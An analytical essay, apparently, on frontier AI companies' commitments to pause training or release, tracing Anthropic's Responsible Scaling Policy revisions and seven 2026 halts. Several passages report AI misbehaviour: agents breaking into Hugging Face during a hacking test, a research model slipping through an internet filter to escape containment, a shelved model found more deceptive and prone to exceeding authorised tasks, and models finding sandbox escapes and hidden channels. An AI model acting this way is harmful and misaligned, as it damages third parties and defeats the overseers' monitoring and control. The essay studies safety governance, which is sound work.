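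Anthropic staff put their case in a Capability Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decided whether the report showed that the model was far enough from each threshold. If the report did not show this for a threshold, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed it.

The 2024 policy was stricter than the 2023 policy in one respect, because inconclusive evidence now counted against the model, whereas before, training had continued until a test triggered a pause. But outsiders lost the fixed numbers they could have used to check the company's decision, and two executives judged what counted as "far enough". A careful company would probably make better decisions under the 2024 policy, but this is less clear for a company looking for a reason to continue.

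If a model crossed a threshold before the required safeguards were ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers or keeping the weights on an isolated network, rather than pause immediately. If those were inadequate, it would replace the model with a weaker one or delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any other model that became as capable as the one that still needed better security. Anthropic expected to rarely need the stronger restrictions. Under a footnote, it could also lower the required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protections.

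### Halting training and halting release

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which each would set thresholds for intolerable risk. In the extreme, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations could not keep risks below those thresholds. This covers training as well as release, with no exception for a company whose rivals continue. But the commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds.

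The policies that followed are generally clearer about release than about training. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, a model with "High" capability cannot be released until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. A model with "Critical" capability also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open up new ones. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards, and the company's leaders make the final decision.

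The rule for development first mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI tightened its controls without waiting for proof, and its *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating in September. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reported that the company was halting any Astra work that fell short of the required controls. Work that met them could continue, so the halt was narrower than the one in Anthropic's 2023 policy.

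OpenAI has since added a trigger that does not depend on a capability test. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that check models during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This kind of trigger responds to what a model does, but it only helps if the monitors detect the breach and staff can respond before the harm is done.

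In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company described full safety cases, like those in aviation, as a goal and said it was still writing the framework. If OpenAI makes the requirement binding, its procedure will resemble a permit system for each run more than a conditional pause.

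If a model reached a warning level before its safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, allowed the company to put further development or deployment on hold or to add other protocols, such as more precise tests. The September 2025 version focused on a safety case before external launch, and extended this to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

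xAI's framework of August 2025 was mostly about systems already in use. The company would temporarily shut down a system if running it would materially and unjustifiably raise the likelihood of a catastrophe. Its numerical limits applied to deployment, and some were lenient. On one test of honesty, a model qualified if it lied less than half the time.

Anthropic's policy of July 2026 commits it to delay development in two situations, both involving a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It would then wait until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it would wait until its own protections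 were as good. Neither situation covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, which is when a promise to stop would be hardest to keep.

### How firm are the promises on paper?

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the policies of 12 companies in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave quotations and reasons for each score. By their standard, a company that cannot achieve the controls it needs should commit to pausing development or deployment until it can.

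The companies' policies scored between 8% (Cohere) and 34% (Anthropic) overall, with a median of 18%. On pausing, most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. A company that has never said how much risk is too much can always decide that it has not reached the limit and does not need to pause.

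Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the standard is demanding for such a young field. It is not out of reach, since a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a careful company with a vague policy would score poorly. They also predate the changes that Anthropic and OpenAI made in 2026, and Anthropic earned its 34% while it still promised to pause.

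Vague wording matters more now that some of these policies have legal force. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is unclear. A regulator would struggle to fine a company for continuing to train a model if the company had promised only to consider a pause.

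## Why did Anthropic withdraw its promise to pause alone?

Anthropic's promise to pause was firmer than most, and it lasted until 24 February 2026. It last appeared in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in which the company publicly promised "not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards would keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced this with a list of what Anthropic will do on its own and a more demanding list of what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic no longer has to stop if it falls short of the second list.

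### What replaced the promise

The main parts of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) are industry-wide recommendations, a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The recommendations match dangerous abilities to the safeguards that Anthropic believes would keep catastrophic risk low if all frontier developers adopted them. The table compares the recommendations with Anthropic's own plans, using the text of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026).

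| What the AI can do | What Anthropic plans to do regardless of rivals | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its level 3 protections or better | A strong argument that neither users nor thieves could do much more harm with the model |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend protections at least that strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting the threat | The same argument, covering well-funded teams, probably with security against state-level theft |
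| Commit serious sabotage while working with wide access to sensitive systems | Publish what it knows about its models' abilities and behaviour, and how it monitors them | A strong argument that the AI will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, and publish the findings | A strong argument that state-backed attackers, the company's own insiders and the AI itself are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

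Anthropic expects to meet its recommendations on known weapons and on sabotage. For AI that automates research, it expects to lead the industry in safety practices but won't guarantee any level of safety. The gap between its recommendations and its plans is widest for the most capable models, where the promise to pause alone would have mattered most.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strict future safeguards, which it could relax if rivals were laxer. It now starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. It did not remove any safeguard already in use.

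The Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic intends to reach but does not bind itself to, and it will publicly grade its own progress on them. One goal was to build an automated system that finds jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met this goal in October, nearly three months early.

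Every three to six months, Anthropic must produce a Risk Report that estimates the overall risk from its models, including the riskier ones it uses only internally, and explains why the benefits justify that risk. The August *Risk Report* (2026) divided its case on misalignment into eight claims and listed as one limitation that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believed.

Anthropic might instead conclude that AI across the industry poses a high risk, and justify continuing partly by arguing that rivals would create much of that risk anyway. It would then have to compare itself with those rivals and describe its efforts to warn the public and seek regulation. If the comparison played a major role in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, would both have to approve. Anthropic can therefore continue training its models after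 publishing a finding that they are dangerous.

Outside review is required only when a model has reached the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has cut important information from the public report. Since April, the trust has also been able to request a review.

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July without restoring the promise. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought fit. In July it narrowed the automated-research threshold, which does not count as crossed if the overall pace of progress is steady or slowing, even when AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be.

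Version 3.4 appears to be the latest. A later revision is possible, because *Classifier Regular Update Requirement* (2026), from the terms-tracking service ConductAtlas, lists Anthropic's policy text as dated 14 August. But the policy changes listed in the August Risk Report all match versions 3.2 to 3.4.

### The problem of careless rivals

Anthropic's main reason was that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. It argued that if it paused to build safeguards while others continued without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

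Anthropic had originally hoped that when a model reached a capability threshold, the company could add its own safeguards and use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act too. It hoped governments would be helping by the time the safeguards became too demanding for one company. Instead, Anthropic wrote, American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little progress at the federal level.

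The argument is much stronger against a long pause than a short one. A developer that stops for three weeks to finish a security upgrade will still be near the frontier afterwards, but after three years it probably won't be, because its rivals will have trained several generations of models. The old policy set no length for a pause, which would last until the safeguards were ready, so the strength of the argument depends largely on how long the safeguards would take.

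The case for withdrawing the promise also depends on whether Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes AI safer. The company believes it does, through its research and the example it sets, and Amodei argues that the example has more influence when Anthropic is in the lead. That may be true, but a company that makes its money from frontier models has an obvious interest in believing it. If Anthropic's example has little effect on rivals, leaving the frontier would do less harm than the company supposes.

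Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had worked with METR on the original idea for RSPs, agreed that pausing alone would probably backfire. He thought some companies close behind would treat the pause as an opportunity, so he did not see the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone would prefer to stop together.

A Pentagon ultimatum might have affected when Anthropic announced the change, but it can't have been the origin, because Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* noted that the announcement didn't mention the Pentagon, which was pressing the company to give the military unfettered access to its model by that Friday or face penalties.

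### The grey zone

Karnofsky's most important further reason is what he calls the grey zone, the period when a developer can no longer show that its model is safe enough but cannot yet show that it is dangerous. He thinks this period could be very long.

His example is biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards (ASL-3) because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not establish that a novice could make a weapon. Laboratory studies might settle the question, but they take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

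Because the 2024 policy counted inconclusive evidence against the model, Anthropic would have had to act as soon as it couldn't rule out danger, while governments might have waited for clear evidence of danger. Until then, the company would have been asking the world to join a pause it couldn't show was necessary.

Karnofsky expected people to see a company that paused alone as deluded and crying wolf, and expected its rivals to find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. Williams and Freund thought a pause would credibly show that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have spurred others to act. Both views are guesses about politics. Pausing is expensive for a company, which makes its warning more believable, but sceptics may still conclude that it has misjudged the danger.

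Karnofsky thought pausing alone could be the best option in some future circumstances, depending on the evidence and on who would find it persuasive. But he did not believe he could specify those circumstances in advance well enough to commit a company to them.

The grey zone supports a moratorium at least as well as it supports Anthropic's rewrite. If proving safety may become impossible years before anyone can prove danger, waiting for proof of danger offers little protection in the meantime. Karnofsky would reply that the political will for a moratorium is missing too. He thought events since 2023 were worse news for campaigns to pause immediately than for RSPs.

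### The pressure not to find a danger

A company that promises to stop when a model crosses a threshold has a reason to decide that the model hasn't crossed it. Karnofsky felt this pressure inside Anthropic as its models approached the higher thresholds. One covered models that could substantially help a moderately well-resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction, and another covered models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Declaring either threshold crossed could have been extremely damaging to the company, because its policy would then have required a pause or slowdown, and Karnofsky thought the public would have benefited little.

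He described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but Anthropic is his employer, and outsiders could not easily have noticed a judgement that was slightly too favourable.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached a lower threshold, the ability to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The company admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed both the threshold and the requirement.

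The sequence looks bad, though the stakes here were fairly low. Anthropic had already promised sabotage risk reports for its stronger models, and it published one for Opus 4.6 the same day, so it did much of what crossing the threshold would have required.

If the threat of a pause distorted these judgements, removing it should have made them more candid. The evidence since then is mixed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold. By then no pause depended on the answer, so the difficulty of measuring AI progress may be enough to cause such disagreements. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic did declare the automated-research threshold met in November. That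 fits Karnofsky's prediction that a company will be more honest about danger when honesty has milder consequences for it, though the drawback is that less now happens when the company reports a danger.

### Safeguards that one company could build, and some it couldn't

Karnofsky's best example of the old policy working is the safeguards of May 2025. The policy required filters that would stop people from using Anthropic's models to make chemical or biological weapons, even if they tried hard to bypass the filters. Anthropic's researchers prioritized building them largely because of this requirement.

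After the filters were invented, other teams had to install them in the company's products and keep them running cheaply. Staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions the filters had blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partners selling the models used the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. The policy made it clear to all of them that the company's leaders wanted this done. Karnofsky doubts that Anthropic would have achieved the same protection without something like it.

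Karnofsky counts this as only a partial success because he is unsure the protection was worth the effort. The results on security were more mixed. The policy led Anthropic to invest more in protecting its model weights, including limits on how much data could leave its systems, but he worries that this drew attention away from dull, general improvements that would help against many threats.

Staff also disagreed about what level 3 security meant. Some thought it should stop even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access from stealing a model. Anthropic settled the matter on 14 May 2025 by excluding all sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covers, where previously it had excluded only those working for a state. The company reasoned that would-be bioweapon makers were more likely to get help through a jailbreak than a stolen model. That is plausible, but Anthropic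 activated the safeguards and met its requirement in the same month that it relaxed part of the requirement.

The next levels were much harder. Most people at Anthropic understood the old policy to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers once models reached the higher thresholds, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that this would happen within two years. The research organisation RAND has described a security level that should withstand top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. It judged that level "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

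Karnofsky saw no plausible way to get that kind of security in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting the models heavily enough to have a similar effect. The earlier goal had motivated staff because it was difficult but achievable. When the goal seemed out of reach, they could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make small improvements and hope the deadline would be extended.

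Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but wrote that it rejected this because it would undermine the spirit of the policy. Openly dropping the requirement seems better than pretending to satisfy it. But a supporter of the original policy might answer that it was supposed to bind in exactly this situation, because if nobody can secure a model against theft by a hostile state, that is a reason not to train it.

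It is also unclear how much the threat of a pause contributed to the success of 2025. Karnofsky thinks most of the motivation came from everyone knowing that Anthropic had announced a goal and would be embarrassed to miss it. The Roadmap keeps that motivation but drops the threat. Anthropic finished its jailbreak-finding system early, which gives his view some support, but the evidence is limited because the company picks its own goals and chooses ones it can achieve.

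### When would Anthropic still have to delay?

Appendix A of the new policy keeps a small part of the old promise. It requires Anthropic to delay in the two situations described earlier, when it has a clear lead and when every close competitor has strong safeguards. Both requirements apply only to models past the automated-research threshold, so a model that could help people make biological weapons but could not dramatically speed up AI research would never trigger a required delay.

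The clear-lead condition requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Karnofsky himself says it is difficult to know what rivals can do, especially with models they are still training or use only internally. Even if Anthropic had the evidence, it could resume once it no longer believed it had a significant lead. Suppose it were four months ahead and considered any lead over two months significant. If its rivals kept up their pace, the required delay would last about two months, whether or not the safeguards were ready.

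The other condition isn't met if even one relevant competitor is careless, or merely secretive. If there were four relevant competitors, each with an independent 70% chance of being able to make a strong safety case, the chance that all four could would be 0.7⁴, or about 24%. The chances probably aren't independent, since companies copy one another's methods and may face the same laws, so the real figure could be higher. But the condition also requires Anthropic to be behind on safety, and Anthropic expects to lead the industry, so a delay under this condition would mean that its whole strategy had gone wrong.

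If every company adopted the same terms, each would have to put strong safeguards in place once its competitors had them, but in a close race none would have to do so first.

Delays under Appendix A are therefore likely to be rare, and those that depend on Anthropic having a lead are likely to be short. Karnofsky sees the appendix mainly as a signal of intentions and thinks its benefits and drawbacks are both fairly small. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to copy any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better and no more costly to adopt, but it doesn't have to delay anything to do so. In cases the appendix doesn't cover, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing, which leaves the decision entirely to the company.

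### Did Anthropic break a promise?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. He concluded that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

In the online discussion of Karnofsky's account, one critic recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had said the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. The critic said employees had contrasted the policy with vaguer assurances about not advancing AI capabilities, and had said people should hold Anthropic to it. Another critic said people had made career decisions because of the promise to pause.

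A more basic complaint was that Anthropic had never really committed itself to anything. If the company can change its conditions for pausing at any time, a pause depends on whether its leaders favor one when those conditions are met. On this view, the policy was a statement of current intentions, and Anthropic should have called it that.

Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He guessed that stories of people relying on the promise had some truth to them, but was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen. He had always expected such a new kind of policy to change a lot, and wanted people to judge the changes on their merits. He also denied that Anthropic could revise the policy "anytime", since this revision had taken a year of effort. That effort shows there was friction inside the company, but it doesn't help outsiders who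 were counting on the original terms.

Karnofsky also answers that RSPs had an escape clause from the start, in METR's 2023 proposal. He says he never hoped for responsible companies to stop while others carried on. He wanted RSPs to push companies to build safeguards and to give regulators something to copy.

METR's clause supports his claim about what the designers intended, but Anthropic's own policy was stricter at first. Williams and Freund explain that the 2023 text let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic widened this exception to cover any developer that had passed or was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate. People who relied on the 2023 wording have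 a much stronger complaint than those who arrived after the change, although the wider clause was in a footnote and many readers evidently missed it.

Anthropic could have kept the promise and invoked the clause when it had to. Karnofsky thought this would have gone badly because of the grey zone. METR had imagined a company announcing an immediate catastrophic danger, but he now believed that a company would probably be unable to prove one. Other developers would then learn that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient without alarming anyone. He preferred to change the policy early and explain why, though rivals could draw much the same lesson from that change.

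Williams and Freund, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they agreed that careless rivals were a real problem. They thought it better to be honest about this than to keep a promise the company would not follow, and that the Risk Reports and Roadmap partly made up for the loss of the promise. But they also thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise would have drawn heavy public scrutiny, whereas admitting the risk in a report and defending the release there probably won't. They also feared that other companies would weaken their policies without adding anything in return.

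That judgement is reasonable overall, but Williams and Freund identify ways Anthropic could have given up less. It could have guaranteed minimum staffing for its safety goals, or required board approval to release any model above a set level of capability. Neither would have needed a rival's cooperation. Anthropic now sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

Anthropic could still choose to pause after dropping the promise. On 30 November 2026, Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safeguards could keep up. The policy did not require this pause, and it does not prevent Anthropic from reversing the decision.

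### Would a legal requirement fail in the same way?

Anthropic's main objection was to pausing alone. A law that applied to every frontier developer in a country would largely remove the competitive penalty for pausing among those developers, though rivals abroad would still be a problem. No company could rewrite such a law. Karnofsky allowed that even the long slowdown needed for the highest security levels might be a good idea if the rest of the industry could be relied on to do the same.

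The grey zone would be less of a problem under such a law. Legislators could require developers to show that risks were low before continuing, so nobody would have to prove danger during a race. Karnofsky would recommend something like this if the political will existed, with developers making their case to a regulator as drug companies do. The law would be hard to pass, since legislators may want the same proof of danger that Anthropic has been unable to give them.

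Under a legal pause, companies would still be under pressure not to find a danger. That pressure could get worse, because a company that ran its own tests would know that a bad result meant a pause it could not cancel. Anthropic's recommendations address this by having third parties decide which developers must make a safety case and whether the case is good enough. Without independent judges, a legal pause could fail for one of the same reasons as a voluntary one.

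Williams and Freund list California, New York and the European Union among the places where company policies like Anthropic's have shaped regulation. Karnofsky did not think any government had come close to requiring a pause under set conditions. In his experience, officials are much more willing to require what companies already do, which makes losing Anthropic's example a real drawback. He recognised that officials might now dismiss the industry's safety recommendations as empty talk. They might also conclude that companies cannot keep the risks low without regulation, and he thought there was truth in both views.

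## What has actually halted training or release?

Between June and November 2026, companies and the US government stopped some part of frontier AI work at least seven times. Three began because a model had already done something it shouldn't have. Only one clearly followed the process in the companies' policies, in which work stops when a model reaches a preset capability threshold and doesn't resume until the safeguards are ready.

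| Start | What stopped | Trigger | Who decided | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Access to Anthropic's two most advanced models | Government order | US Commerce Department | 19 days |
| By July | Staff access to an OpenAI model built for long tasks | Incidents during use | OpenAI | Until it had added new tests and monitoring |
| July | Research runs with tools, then some reinforcement learning | Incident: break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI | Two weeks for most of the training, longer for the largest run |
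| 7 August | Work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | Preset threshold | OpenAI | Varied by task |
| 20 September | Training, testing and tool use for OpenAI's most capable models | Incident: a model reached the internet | OpenAI | Up to 11 days |
| September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Test results | OpenAI | Successor released in November |
| November | General release of new advanced Anthropic models | Company's view that safeguards were lagging | Anthropic | Until safeguards catch up |

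### Halts that followed an incident

The first of OpenAI's halts, described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), was small. The company had given some staff a model trained to work on one problem for a long time, and it paused access after the model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not caught. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's behaviour on long tasks, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control.

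The second did much more harm. In July, agents running on another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were being tested for hacking ability at the time, so a dangerous-capability evaluation itself caused harm.

OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then decided task by task what else could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

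Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if it felt that "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This trigger is much looser than a capability threshold because it depends on what the company's leaders feel. It led to a halt that OpenAI's written policy had not clearly required. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company then began rewriting that policy.

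Each task had to meet stricter security rules before it could resume. OpenAI isolated untrusted code more strongly and redesigned its network so that breaking into one service would not be enough to reach the internet. It had previously monitored only the work it considered riskiest, but it extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the models it covers, and OpenAI said the security work had greatly delayed its research.

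The monitors rely partly on the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) pointed out that this reasoning does not always show a model's real goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

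The new controls failed less than a month later. On 20 September, an internal research model was answering a question in a training exercise that was supposed to give it only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filter on internet addresses and used it to contact an outside chatbot. In its safety case, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would catch it if it did, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

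The second assumption held. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes of the escape, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown did not work, and nobody stopped the run by hand for another two and a half hours. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule for such alerts applied here, staff should have stopped the run within about 50 minutes of the escape, but they took nearly three hours.

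OpenAI first stopped only the affected run. It later decided to pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, so the full halt was probably somewhat shorter than the 11 days between the escape and 1 October. Before resuming, OpenAI had to confirm that the gap was closed and attack its own system to look for others. Even then, the model that escaped would not resume, and OpenAI planned to replace it with a new run that included more alignment training.

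Since the restart, frontier training has had no live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central system that can cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Work also stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). These changes directly address the failure of 20 September, though the earlier system also had an automatic stop.

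It is less clear that OpenAI waited long enough. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the new defences. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. This doesn't prove that the restart was reckless, since any large system has some vulnerabilities. But OpenAI had set the conditions for resuming and decided for itself that it had met them.

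### Halts that followed a test

The Astra case is the best example so far of a conditional pause working roughly as intended. OpenAI restricted work on the model on 7 August (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026), before it had confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level for cyberattacks, which the company had defined in advance. One way for a model to reach that level is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

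The evidence became stronger over the next few weeks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the training data, so it built another version from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws, all in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, and during the test it found and used two unreported flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, it built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a web page.

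OpenAI therefore acted before it was sure, as a cautious policy calls for in the grey zone, and further testing supported the decision. The case was unusually easy, though, because a working attack on a browser is hard to dispute, while a test of whether a novice could make a biological weapon gives less definite results.

The halt was also fairly mild, since work that met the new rules continued, and OpenAI moved safety research to the secure systems first. By 1 September, the company had decided that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. In tests of attempts to bypass its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's other filters were left to stop the rest.

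OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave as the agents in the Hugging Face incident had. It gave models very hard hacking problems and left tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In 2023, Hubinger thought nobody could yet reliably build this kind of test, which measures what a model chooses to do. Astra's result is encouraging, but it can't rule out that the model would behave differently with a real target.

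OpenAI had planned to release a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but shelved it in September after it did worse on broadly similar tests. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

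Shelving a model differs from pausing its training. OpenAI withheld an unsatisfactory model from the public without committing to stop developing stronger ones, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026). It still gave up a planned release because of the model's behaviour, which most of the 2023 policies barely covered, rather than its abilities. OpenAI had already added an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it, which is well before release.

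### The order from Washington

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although an executive order that same month had disclaimed any licensing requirement and called for a voluntary framework.

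The order removed one of the main weaknesses of the companies' promises, because Anthropic could not decide for itself when to resume. But it covered access to finished models, not training. It also gave outsiders little idea of what would trigger the next order or end it. In November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). A company can't prepare to meet a standard it hasn't seen, and the public can't tell whether officials are applying one consistently.

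### A threshold that required no halt

In August, while OpenAI was holding back its largest training run, Anthropic said that a pause on its own most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios.

METR thought Anthropic's August Risk Report understated how much the company's AI research had accelerated. On 5 November METR published its own estimate, based partly on Anthropic's internal data, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but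 the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement.

Five days later Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It made the declaration in an amended S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Anthropic said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. Under its policy, either expected or observed acceleration can meet the threshold.

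The declaration triggered the policy's commitments on security research, logging and published findings. But meeting the threshold would require Anthropic to delay development only if the company had a clear lead, or if it lagged behind close competitors that all had strong safeguards.

The 2025 wording would have had much harsher consequences. As most people at Anthropic understood it, the company would have needed security against state-backed hackers or an equivalent interim protection. Without either, it would have had to stop using the model and pause training any other model that became as capable, unless it invoked the footnote about careless rivals.

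The two versions define the threshold differently, however. The 2025 threshold was effective compute growing at twice its 2018–2024 pace, or about 1,200-fold in a year. The current threshold is AI doubling the pace of progress more broadly. METR measured improvement on tasks and compared it with a more recent period than either policy uses. A doubling on METR's measure could correspond to more or less than a doubling on the old one, so the same evidence might not have crossed the 2025 threshold.

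Anthropic voluntarily halted new releases at the end of November. The halt is hard to classify as a response to an incident, a single test result or a preset threshold.

### How much can seven cases show?

Supporters of conditional pauses can point out that OpenAI stopped valuable work while its closest rival said it had no need to. This is evidence against the strongest version of the claim that competition makes a voluntary pause impossible, but it is much weaker evidence about long pauses. Apart from a few individual tasks and models, OpenAI's halts lasted weeks, and a company can lose a few weeks without falling far behind. No company has yet had to choose between keeping a promise to pause and staying at the frontier.

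The incidents fit the moratorium camp's warnings better. OpenAI's existing tests had missed the long-running model's failures, and the September escape exposed a mistake in a safety case the company was relying on. In both cases OpenAI learned about the weakness from a model's behaviour, and it was fortunate that the harm was limited. A policy that waits for such evidence would do badly if the first serious failure were too severe to recover from.

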